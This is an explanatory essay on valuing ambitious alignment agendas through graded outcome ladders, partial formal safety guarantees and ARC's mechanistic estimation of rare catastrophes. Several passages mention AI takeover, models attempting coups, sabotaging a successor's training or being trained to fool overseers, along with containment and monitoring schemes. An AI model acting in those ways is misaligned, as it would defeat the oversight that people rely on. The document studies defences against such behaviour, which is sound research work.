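# Graded outcomes and continuous payoffs in estimating the value of ambitious alignment research

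## Why not simply ask whether an alignment agenda will succeed?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of this work is organised into agendas, which are connected programmes of research, each aimed at one solution to an alignment problem. Arb Research's December 2025 review of technical alignment research lists these agendas and gives most of them a "theory of change", a short account of how the work would make AI safer.

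Some of this work is incremental. By the review's rough count, more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, improve existing models by adjusting their outputs in training. An ambitious agenda aims for a method that would still work for AI far more capable than today's, and even its supporters may think it will probably fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for instance, wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal workings. Its summary *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a technology that would flag deception inside a model during training and let developers train against those flags. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the related goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, but concedes that it may be impossible.

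Anyone who funds or joins such an agenda has to compare it with safer options. They usually do this by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Philosophers and economists use a more general version called expected utility theory, where "utility" measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes it as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Funders tend to count something more concrete, such as deaths prevented. *Hits-Based Giving*, in which the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving describes its method, compares a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Both have an expected value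 of 500 deaths prevented, so they are equally good by that measure.

### The binary model

The riskier of those two grants has exactly two outcomes. Carried over to research, that gives the binary model, an estimate that allows only full success, with one probability and one value, or failure worth zero:

EV = pV − c

Here p is the probability of full success, V its value, and c the cost, in the same units as V. The cost covers what the money and the researchers would have achieved elsewhere. The model is appealing because it needs only three numbers and its user must state how likely the agenda is to work.

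A published estimate shows a limitation of asking only whether an agenda will succeed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains a decision to return as ARC's executive director and puts the chance of achieving ARC's "most ambitious goals" at about 10%. Christiano thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Including "other smaller paths to impact", Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to lower that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

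The fall in that example is 0.4 percentage points. If full success were the only source of it, success would have to be worth 0.4 ÷ 0.10 = 4 points on average, enough to bring a 20% risk down to 16%. But the smaller paths supply part of the 0.4, and Christiano does not say how large a part. Somebody who wanted to check the estimate could argue about the 10% for a long time without touching that missing share. (The numbers date from August 2026 and may have moved. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports the view, from an interview that November, that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.)

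Christiano defines full success at ARC by three conditions: ARC can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, the same methods work for models trained on real-world data, and the explanations yield estimates good enough to answer questions that nobody could settle by running the model many times. ARC could meet one of these and miss the others. In the discussion under the post, Christiano says that explaining just the AlgZoo models, a set of tiny networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, would be "a huge milestone". Christiano also describes a less ambitious capability, which is to estimate the chance that a thorough investigation of an incident, with all the AI shut down, would find something horribly wrong. That would deliver most of what ARC wants, though it would be "far from bulletproof". The binary model must count each of these results as either a success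 or a failure.

The exchange under Gao's post is an even harder case for the binary model, because it includes a coherent position that pV − c cannot represent. One commenter argues that humans cannot fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold. On the binary model, p is then close to zero and the agenda is worth roughly −c. Yet the same commenter likes most of the research directions involved and wants them in the field's overall portfolio, because they seem especially likely to give researchers new abilities.

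### The outcome ladder

The remedy is to list the outcomes in between. A tier is one of several mutually exclusive outcomes, ranked by how much the research achieved, each with its own probability and value. The full ordered set, from no useful result to complete success, is an outcome ladder. If tier k has probability p_k and value v_k, then

EV = Σ p_k v_k − c

where the sum runs over all the tiers and the probabilities add up to 100%. The binary model is the special case in which every tier below the top has a value of zero.

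Funders already reason partly in this way. Coefficient Giving would ideally assign a probability to every possible outcome, but in practice its staff often consider the best and worst plausible cases, and they favour projects where "even partial success could be highly valuable". Some agendas also have more than one level of success. Arb Research's review describes one that aims to build AI systems that settle for a good enough result instead of maximising. Under its theory of change, humanity would keep some share of the future where it would otherwise have kept none, and there is a small chance that the method would turn out to be the way to build fully aligned AI.

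Two invented agendas show how the extra tiers can affect a comparison. The units of value are arbitrary, and both agendas cost the same.

| Tier | Value | Chance under A | Contribution to A | Chance under B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Guarantee limited to some uses | 60 | 5% | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Useful tool | 5 | 20% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
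| Nothing | 0 | 74% | 0 | 98.8% | 0 |
| **Expected value before costs** | | | **14** | | **12** |

On the binary model, agenda A is worth 10 units and agenda B is worth 12, so B ranks first. On the ladder, A is worth 14 and B is still worth 12, so A ranks first. Each agenda's estimated chance of solving the problem is the same in both cases. The ranking changes only because the ladder includes 4 units of A's value that the binary model counts as zero.

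The ladder changes how the agendas rank, but the change in their estimated values can matter more. Suppose each agenda costs 11 units. Under the binary model, a funder would back B for a net gain of 1 and reject A, which would have a net loss of 1. Under the ladder, both agendas are worth funding, and A is the better choice, with a net gain of 3.

Forecasters can also estimate the chance that A reaches at least a given tier, rather than the chance that it ends exactly there. Some may find this easier, and it gives the same total. The chance of a useful tool or better is 20% + 5% + 1% = 26%, the chance of a limited guarantee or better is 6%, and the chance of a full solution is 1%. Each chance is then multiplied by the value its tier adds to the one below, which is 5 units for a tool, 55 for going from a tool to a guarantee, and 940 for going from a guarantee to a full solution.

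0.26 × 5 + 0.06 × 55 + 0.01 × 940 = 1.3 + 3.3 + 9.4 = 14

In general, with v_0 = 0 for the bottom tier, the threshold form is

EV = Σ P(at least tier k) × (v_k − v_(k−1)) − c

The calculation works because the value of any tier is the sum of the steps up to it. The 1,000 units of a full solution are 5 + 55 + 940, so the 1% chance of reaching it is included in all three terms. The arithmetic would be the same even if the research reached a full solution without first producing a useful tool or any other lower-tier result.

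The threshold form also leads straight to the continuous case. Add more and more tiers, with smaller and smaller steps between them, and the ladder turns into a continuous payoff distribution, a probability distribution over a whole range of values. If X is the value that the agenda ends up producing and f is its probability density, then

EV = ∫ x f(x) dx − c

If X cannot be negative, this equals the integral of P(X > x) over all x from zero upwards, minus c. The integral adds up the probability that the agenda's value exceeds each possible level. If the research can do harm, the formula also subtracts the integral of P(X < x) over all x below zero.

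### What belongs in a tier

The tiers must not overlap, but it is easy to overlap them by accident. Suppose an estimator takes the three "at least" probabilities for agenda A and multiplies each by the full value of its tier. The total is 0.26 × 5 + 0.06 × 60 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.9 units, which is 0.9 too high because a world with a full solution is also counted as having a guarantee and a tool. If the estimator believes those values do add up, perhaps because the tool would be useful for other work even after a full solution, the extra value belongs in the top tier, where others can see and dispute it.

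The estimator also has to choose where the top tier begins. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts the problem as solved if people control their superintelligent systems and get the work they want from them, even if the systems never share their values. It distinguishes this from "handling" the problem, where people get by without the main benefits of superintelligence. Under a stricter definition of "solved", a result that yields only control would fall below the top tier. On a ladder of outcomes, the result drops one tier, and the estimator can give that tier nearly the same value as the top one. In the binary model, its value drops from V to zero, so a disagreement over the definition can decide whether the agenda looks worth funding.

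The values in the table are payoffs, which measure how much better an outcome is than what would have happened without the research. A tool worth 10 units to a field that lacks it has a payoff of 5 if there is an even chance that another team would have built it by the same date. For an ambitious agenda, the larger correction is usually for the chance that nobody will need the result. Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work mainly as a backup for that case. If the chance is 25%, a full solution that would be worth 4,000 units if existing methods fail and nothing if they hold has a payoff of 1,000.

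The "nothing" in that sum is too low. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. A better method would presumably be worth something in that case too. Still, an estimator who skipped the comparison and entered 4,000 would overstate the top tier fourfold. The size of the error can vary by tier, since other teams may be much more likely to duplicate a modest tool than a full solution. The error can therefore change how agendas rank as well as inflate their estimated values.

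### Three kinds of gradation

People call an estimate "graded" for three different reasons, and agenda A's limited guarantee, a 5% chance of 60 units, can illustrate all three.

The 5% reflects uncertainty about which tier the agenda will reach. This uncertainty goes away when the research ends, because the guarantee will then either exist or not.

The value of the tier can remain uncertain for years after the research ends. The guarantee might be worth anything from 20 to 100 units, depending on how developers use it, with an average of 60. Tools such as Squiggle let an estimator enter the whole range, but calculating the expected value requires only the average, so agenda A stays at 14 units however wide the range is. That average must cover only the worlds in which the agenda reaches the tier. If guarantees are easiest to obtain for systems that were never very dangerous, the guarantees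 researchers achieve will typically be worth less than those they can imagine.

A payoff can also be a matter of degree when nothing is uncertain. A guarantee might cover 30% of an AI system's uses, or 70%. If each percentage point of coverage is worth 1.2 units, the narrower guarantee is worth 36 units and the wider one 84, so even somebody who knew every fact about the result would need a scale to describe it. The tier labelled "guarantee limited to some uses" groups all such results together, which is fine as long as 60 is a fair average for them. When the results inside a tier differ enormously in value, the estimator has to split the tier or use a continuous distribution.

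### When the binary model is enough

The ladder takes more effort than the binary model. Agenda A needs three probabilities and three values instead of one of each, and every added number is another chance to make an error or to favour a preferred project. A's lead over B is also fragile, since halving the values of its two middle tiers, to 30 and 2.5 units, makes the agendas tie at 12.

The shortcut of counting only full success is reasonable when partial results could not change the decision. Agenda B would need a 1.4% chance of a full solution to match A's 14 units. If that chance were 3%, B would be worth 30 units, and an estimator could choose it without working out the value of A's partial results. The shortcut also ranks agendas correctly when partial results add about the same proportion to each one's value, as may happen among close variants of one approach, though it then undervalues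 all of them relative to other options. In a first screening, where the estimator cannot tell a 0.3% chance of full success from a 3% chance, adding 4 units for partial results to an estimate of 10 makes little difference compared with the tenfold uncertainty about that chance.

The binary formula can also give the same answer as the graded one if success is defined as any useful result. For agenda A, p is then 26%, and V is the average payoff given such a result, which is 14 ÷ 0.26, or about 54 units. The product is again 14. Most binary estimates instead multiply the probability of the best outcome by its value and leave out the lesser outcomes. But calculating the 54 requires thinking about the tiers first. An estimator who believes the long-run future is nearly all-or-nothing, so that partial progress barely changes how things turn out, will still consider the tiers but set the lower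 payoffs close to zero. The usual binary estimate then agrees with the graded one.

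## What does a partial safety guarantee consist of?

A partial guarantee is an assurance weaker than the one researchers wanted, because it only bounds a probability, covers fewer properties or rests on more assumptions. A guarantee can fall short in several of these ways at once. Agenda A's ladder has a single row, worth 60 units, for a "guarantee limited to some uses", but two results in that row may have very little in common.

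*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of agendas that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and it grades its goals by level. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, builds on this framework. The framework starts from the premise that testing can reveal unsafe behaviour but cannot rule it out. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

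### World model, specification and verifier

A guarantee in this framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model and produces evidence that others can audit.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a chemical reactor. The specification might require the temperature to stay below 50°C. The world model would describe how the temperature responds to each valve setting, and the verifier would try to prove that nothing the AI does can push the temperature past 50°C in that model. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the commands themselves, such as whether the AI ever closes a certain valve.

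The verifier, the specification and the world model can each make the guarantee partial. A weaker verifier may only bound the probability of overheating. A narrower specification may cover temperature but not toxic leaks. A cruder world model adds assumptions, perhaps that the pumps never wear out.

The formal definition is graded too. Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and m the world model. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. For the reactor, ψ could be the probability of staying below 50°C for a year, and the permissible set could be all values from 0.999 to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of threshold to collective deliberation.

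The world model may also return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, which lets it represent uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. For example, it could list the actions a human operator might take without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier would then have to check the specification against every action on the list.

### The levels

The paper has a separate scale for each component. The table puts the scales side by side to save space, but Level 4 on one scale, for example, is not equivalent to Level 4 on another.

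| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
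| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
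| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proved bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

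According to "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10. A formal proof needs only Level 9, because a simple program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could read. On each of its three scales, the paper sorts approaches into those that qualify as guaranteed safe, those that fail, and a middle group that comes close or may qualify depending on the details. Its definition rules out a system with no specification, since the verifier would have nothing to check.

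World models have no entry at Level 0, where nobody has written the assumptions down, or at Level 5, where the guarantee needs no assumptions about which world the AI is in. Engineers can sometimes reach Level 4 or 5 by building a model by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers. Where the surroundings are too complicated for that, language models could write the world model as a program. This would put it at Level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

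### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that the AI meets the specification for every input, relative to the world model. A weaker form is a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation, such as 1%. The weakest form is an estimate that would converge to a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's co-authors, explains that nobody can fully trust the current value of an estimate that merely converges, because the calculation may not yet have accounted for some rare way to fail. Trust should grow with more computation.

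An invented example shows why the threshold for strong guarantees is Level 8. The reactor's controller can face a million equally likely situations, and a program has checked 900,000 of them without finding a failure. Someone who knows that count can conclude that at most 100,000 situations lead to overheating, so the probability of overheating is at most 10%. They could not state any bound if they knew only that the program would eventually check every situation. The paper's definition accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit, but does not count them as strong.

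### How a guarantee weakens over time

All three forms depend on the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps in the model. The AI will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

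| Chance of model error per step (ε) | After 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If each step lasts one minute, the guarantee for a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per minute drops to 36.8% after 1,000 steps (about 17 hours) and to almost nothing after 10,000 (about a week). Keeping the guarantee at 99% for a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 52 million per minute.

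These figures are minimums, since the reactor will not overheat every time the model makes a mistake. But the formula assumes that the chance of a new error stays at or below ε however long the model has been right. If ε only limits the overall chance of an error at each step, the minimum chance of staying safe after n steps is 1 − nε. With ε at 1 in 1,000, that is 90% after 100 steps and zero after 1,000. The chance of error may also rise over time, because powerful AI is likely to create situations nobody has seen before.

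One remedy in the paper is to deploy the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Renewal alone does not help, because ten periods of 100 steps at 90.5% each still give 36.8% overall. It helps if somebody corrects the model between periods, or if a monitor detects that events no longer match the model and switches control to a backup system.

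This decay can change a funding estimate. Suppose the 60 units for agenda A's limited guarantee assume that it holds for its full term. If it actually holds with a probability of 36.8%, and is worth nothing when it fails, the tier is worth about 22 units. Agenda A's expected value falls from 14 to 12.1, which leaves it almost level with agenda B's 12. (A failed guarantee can be worth less than nothing if people relied on it.)

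### Why the levels are not an outcome ladder

The levels rank approaches only by how much safety each would provide if it worked, although they resemble the tiers of an outcome ladder. Dalrymple and colleagues give no probability of success and no value for any level. Some of the highest levels are also the least realistic. A Level 7 specification would have to encode everything humans might want, and world models derived from physics would take immense computation. An estimator who gave higher levels more points would reward ambition without accounting for the chance of failure.

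The three scales, for world models, specifications and verifiers, do not combine into a single order. They allow 6 × 8 × 11 = 528 combinations, and many pairs have no obvious ranking. For example, a guarantee for a power-grid controller and one for a household robot might both have Level 9 verifiers. The grid guarantee has a better, fully audited world model (Level 3) but a narrow specification (Level 3), while the robot guarantee has a machine-learned world model (Level 2) but a specification that covers more kinds of harm (Level 5). Which is worth more depends on what could go wrong and how often the models fail. A single system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

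To turn the levels into tiers, an estimator has to decide which combinations belong together, then assign each group a probability and a value. The paper gives a reason not to set all the lower values to zero. It describes "quick partial successes" as plausible and useful, with examples including verified sensors, remote kill switches and AI hardware that provably works only in certain places. According to the paper, these should provide benefits even if the most ambitious versions of the agenda fail, but it gives no estimate of how large the benefits would be.

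### What the proofs for 123 software libraries cover

The clearest existing examples of partial guarantees come from software. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and its partner Theorem released proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

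The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can try only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them up to a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope:

- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).
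- **Program type:** single-threaded, self-contained test programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running with a fixed memory budget under a model of the Linux operating system.
- **Inputs:** any input under 64 MB, at 239 specified entry points.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof-checking program Rocq confirmed them. On the scales in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, this looks like a Level 9 verifier with a Level 3 specification. The guarantee is very strong but covers only a narrow property. A library could give a wrong answer for every file it opens and still satisfy that property, as long as the error did not trigger a crash or a failed check. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the code before it could complete the proofs, so for that code the guarantee applies to the repaired version.

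Claude's project is usually compared with seL4, a small operating-system kernel and one of the best-known pieces of verified software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original seL4 effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Claude's project took a few weeks, and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that it produced 900 times as many lines.

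But the seL4 proofs establish much more about the code they cover. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, reported in August that those for the kernel's security were complete on AArch64, a common processor design. Under a published list of assumptions, the seL4 proofs show that the kernel meets its specification and stops applications from changing or learning information without permission. The libraries' proofs mostly show that a program does not crash. Neither the number of lines nor of libraries measures the value of a guarantee, so an estimator should not treat the Claude project as equal in value to 123 seL4s.

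Researchers soon extended such proofs to more kinds of software. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported an end-to-end proof for a Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) went beyond proving the absence of crashes and proved that the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging protocol has several security properties, including secrecy and authentication.

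In the Signal project, agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. A mistake in those lines could make the security claim false even though every proof is valid. There can also be errors in the software that a verified program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how automated testing of a verified compression program found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to prove the program correct.

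### Objections to guarantees about the physical world

Software is relatively easy to model because engineers design computers to follow exact rules, but reactors, cities and human bodies are much harder. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system will only be about a rough approximation of it.

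Dickson's main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover a short circuit, a faulty transistor or the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to roughly 40%.

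In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality, and would rather researchers studied the threats directly.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model of the reactor may specify only that the temperature stays below 50°C. The model has to allow for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that could not. It does not need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson considers unobtainable for most AI threats. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

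This is a good answer to the claim that guarantees require perfect models, but it does not show that researchers can build adequate models of complex environments. A model that allows for too many possibilities can also make a proof useless, because the verifier would have to reject almost every action the AI proposes.

The argument over dangerous DNA illustrates that trade-off. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes a narrower check, which would compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss some of the dangers on Dickson's list, such as someone using gene editing to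 insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. Ammann concedes that the full screening system is too hard for current capabilities. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that the original paper also suggests a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, a guarantee that is easier to achieve because it covers less.

Specifications face a similar problem. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any formal specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. Ammann proposes specifying which states a particular system must not enter instead of defining harm in general. Using two controllers can make the task even easier. An advanced AI runs the system while a simple, trusted controller stands by, and the verifier checks only that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to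 safety over the next couple of steps. The trusted controller takes over if it would soon be unable to do this. If a safe fallback exists, this design would also partly answer Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) raises a more theoretical objection. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a trusted system as one that people assume is safe. It proves that a system with both properties cannot always match human ability, because some problems will be easy for a person and impossible for the system. The paper notes that the result may not apply to practical definitions of safety. In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, gives a general reply to arguments of this type. He says that engineers need to verify only the programs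 they have designed for verification, not every possible program. This limits which systems can have guarantees, and those systems may be somewhat less capable.

Dickson also doubts that AI will make the work much easier in time. The recent software projects count against the most pessimistic version of this view, because AI can now write proofs that would once have taken experts years. But Dickson expected AI to help with proofs and saw modelling and specification as the harder parts. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that the bottleneck has moved there. In the Signal project, humans still guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Progress on proofs is therefore weak evidence that guarantees for physical systems are close.

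Even a valid proof about a physical machine doesn't establish that the machine in front of the user is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks verifying this would take intensive, continuous inspections. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that they work only if people can trust the hardware.

The defenders also claim less than the word "guaranteed" may suggest. Ammann considers the approach promising for power grids, supply chains and other areas with well-understood science, but unpromising for chatbots. It would let people use a powerful AI under strict containment, without making the AI's own goals safe. Omohundro similarly focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. One commenter calls this "a partial solution at best" because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. If a ladder's top tier requires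 fully solving alignment, complete success on this agenda would belong in a lower tier.

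## What do results for restricted settings and single components amount to?

The proofs about Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries are narrow, but they cover code that people run. In their early years, ambitious agendas mostly produce results that are further from use. A restricted-setting result holds only for a simplified class of systems, inputs or tasks. A component-level result succeeds on one part of a plan whose other parts remain unsolved. ARC's best result so far is both. It is a fast way to analyse untrained neural networks, and it makes a start on one of the five ingredients in ARC's plan.

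A result for a restricted setting or a single component can be a real advance without making any deployed system safer, so anyone estimating the value of the research has to decide whether to include it among the graded outcomes.

### How ARC plans to measure rare catastrophes

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, such as attempt a coup or sabotage its successor's training. The obvious method is sampling, or running the model on many inputs and counting the failures, but a model that fails once in a billion inputs will almost certainly pass a million tests.

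The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how analyzing a model's workings can help estimate a rare risk. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and the analysis shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds in one run in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

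The 2026 summary of ARC's research, which gives one researcher's view and not an official position, extends this idea to whole models. Software would monitor a model's training and record structure as it forms in the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. An algorithm called an estimator would use that record and a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until that probability was acceptably low, without needing to see a catastrophe first.

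The software has to monitor training because analysing the finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could analyse them in a reasonable time. Therefore, only people with access to the training run could use ARC's full method.

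The plan needs four ingredients and has an optional fifth:

| Ingredient | Where it stands, by ARC's account |
|---|---|
| Estimators that do not rely on sampling | Working for random networks and a few other mathematical problems |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice for the estimator | Many "half-baked thoughts", and no non-trivial problem that ARC fully understands |
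| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little concrete work, but now a set of well-defined technical questions |
| Something to align to: a mathematical function that scores outputs or outcomes | The most neglected part, with tests years away |
| Optional: a way to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons | On hold, with no precise conjecture and no clear idea of how it would work |

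### The Matching Sampling Principle

Work on the first ingredient follows a conjecture that ARC calls the Matching Sampling Principle. In its average-case form, the conjecture is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a program takes n bits as input and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs checked, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. If the program does always output 1, ARC expects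 there to be a short explanation of why, which the estimator needs to get the answer right.

A stronger version of the principle covers every network, however unusual its weights, as long as the estimator receives a suitable explanation. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. Let c be a randomly chosen context for the model, μ_c the model's true average output in that context, G_c the estimate and Var_c the variance of the output. The estimator must satisfy

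E[(G_c − μ_c)²] ≤ ε² E[Var_c]

where E is the average over contexts. The right-hand side is the error somebody would expect from averaging 1/ε² samples, and the estimator may take only about as long as running those samples would. For ε = 0.01, it competes with 10,000 runs of the model. The contexts are there to prevent a cheat, since an explanation that had to cover only one average could simply state it.

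Knowing that an explanation exists would not help much if nobody could find it. ARC therefore has a further version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside training, in roughly the same amount of time. If that works, ARC considers the extra work small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

### The result for random networks

ARC's main success concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each resulting number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate an MLP's average output without running any inputs through it.

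Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes summary statistics, called cumulants, layer by layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how values vary together, and higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. Tracking more orders usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

For a network with a fixed number of layers and n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². If the target error is small enough, the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a speedup proportional to n.

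Wu and colleagues also tested it on networks with 256 units per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, its error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The test most relevant to safety involved rare events. With a budget equal to about 5,695 samples, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same budget is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero.

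All of this holds on average over networks with random weights. The algorithm reads the weights of one particular network, but the guarantee allows exceptions, and trained networks may be among them because training searches for unusual weights. When the researchers trained a small network using the algorithm's estimates, the training was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees hold only for random networks, not partly trained ones. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only one of them trained, but described this as "a fairly narrow setting".

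The inputs are random too, drawn from a bell curve, whereas a chatbot's inputs come from its users. ARC proposes learning about the inputs by ordinary sampling and keeping the mechanistic analysis for the model. The reasoning is that training may have shaped a model to fool its overseers, but nothing has shaped the data that way unless somebody has poisoned it.

The result also does not specify what a model should be aligned to. The algorithm estimates an average output, and somebody still has to define which outputs would be catastrophic. Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the required precision is very high.

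ARC has shown that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling for models with random weights, which contain no learned structure to explain. But the plan depends on explaining what a model has learned.

### What would count for or against ARC's agenda

The clearest test in the ARC summary concerns that missing step. The summary says that good toy examples of finding and using structure, even in simple models of computation, would be "a huge win", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

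Christiano gives the only probabilities. *Returning to ARC* divides the agenda into two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he puts that at less than 50%. Achieving ARC's most ambitious goals, which he gives a 10% chance, also requires ARC to finish before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

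Those numbers don't show why ARC would fail. If there were a 45% chance that both bets were right, there would be a 35% chance that ARC had the right theory but ran out of time or failed in execution. If the chance that both were right were 12%, the chance of failing that way would be only 2%. The difference matters for the lower tiers because other researchers could finish a sound theory but could do much less with a wrong one.

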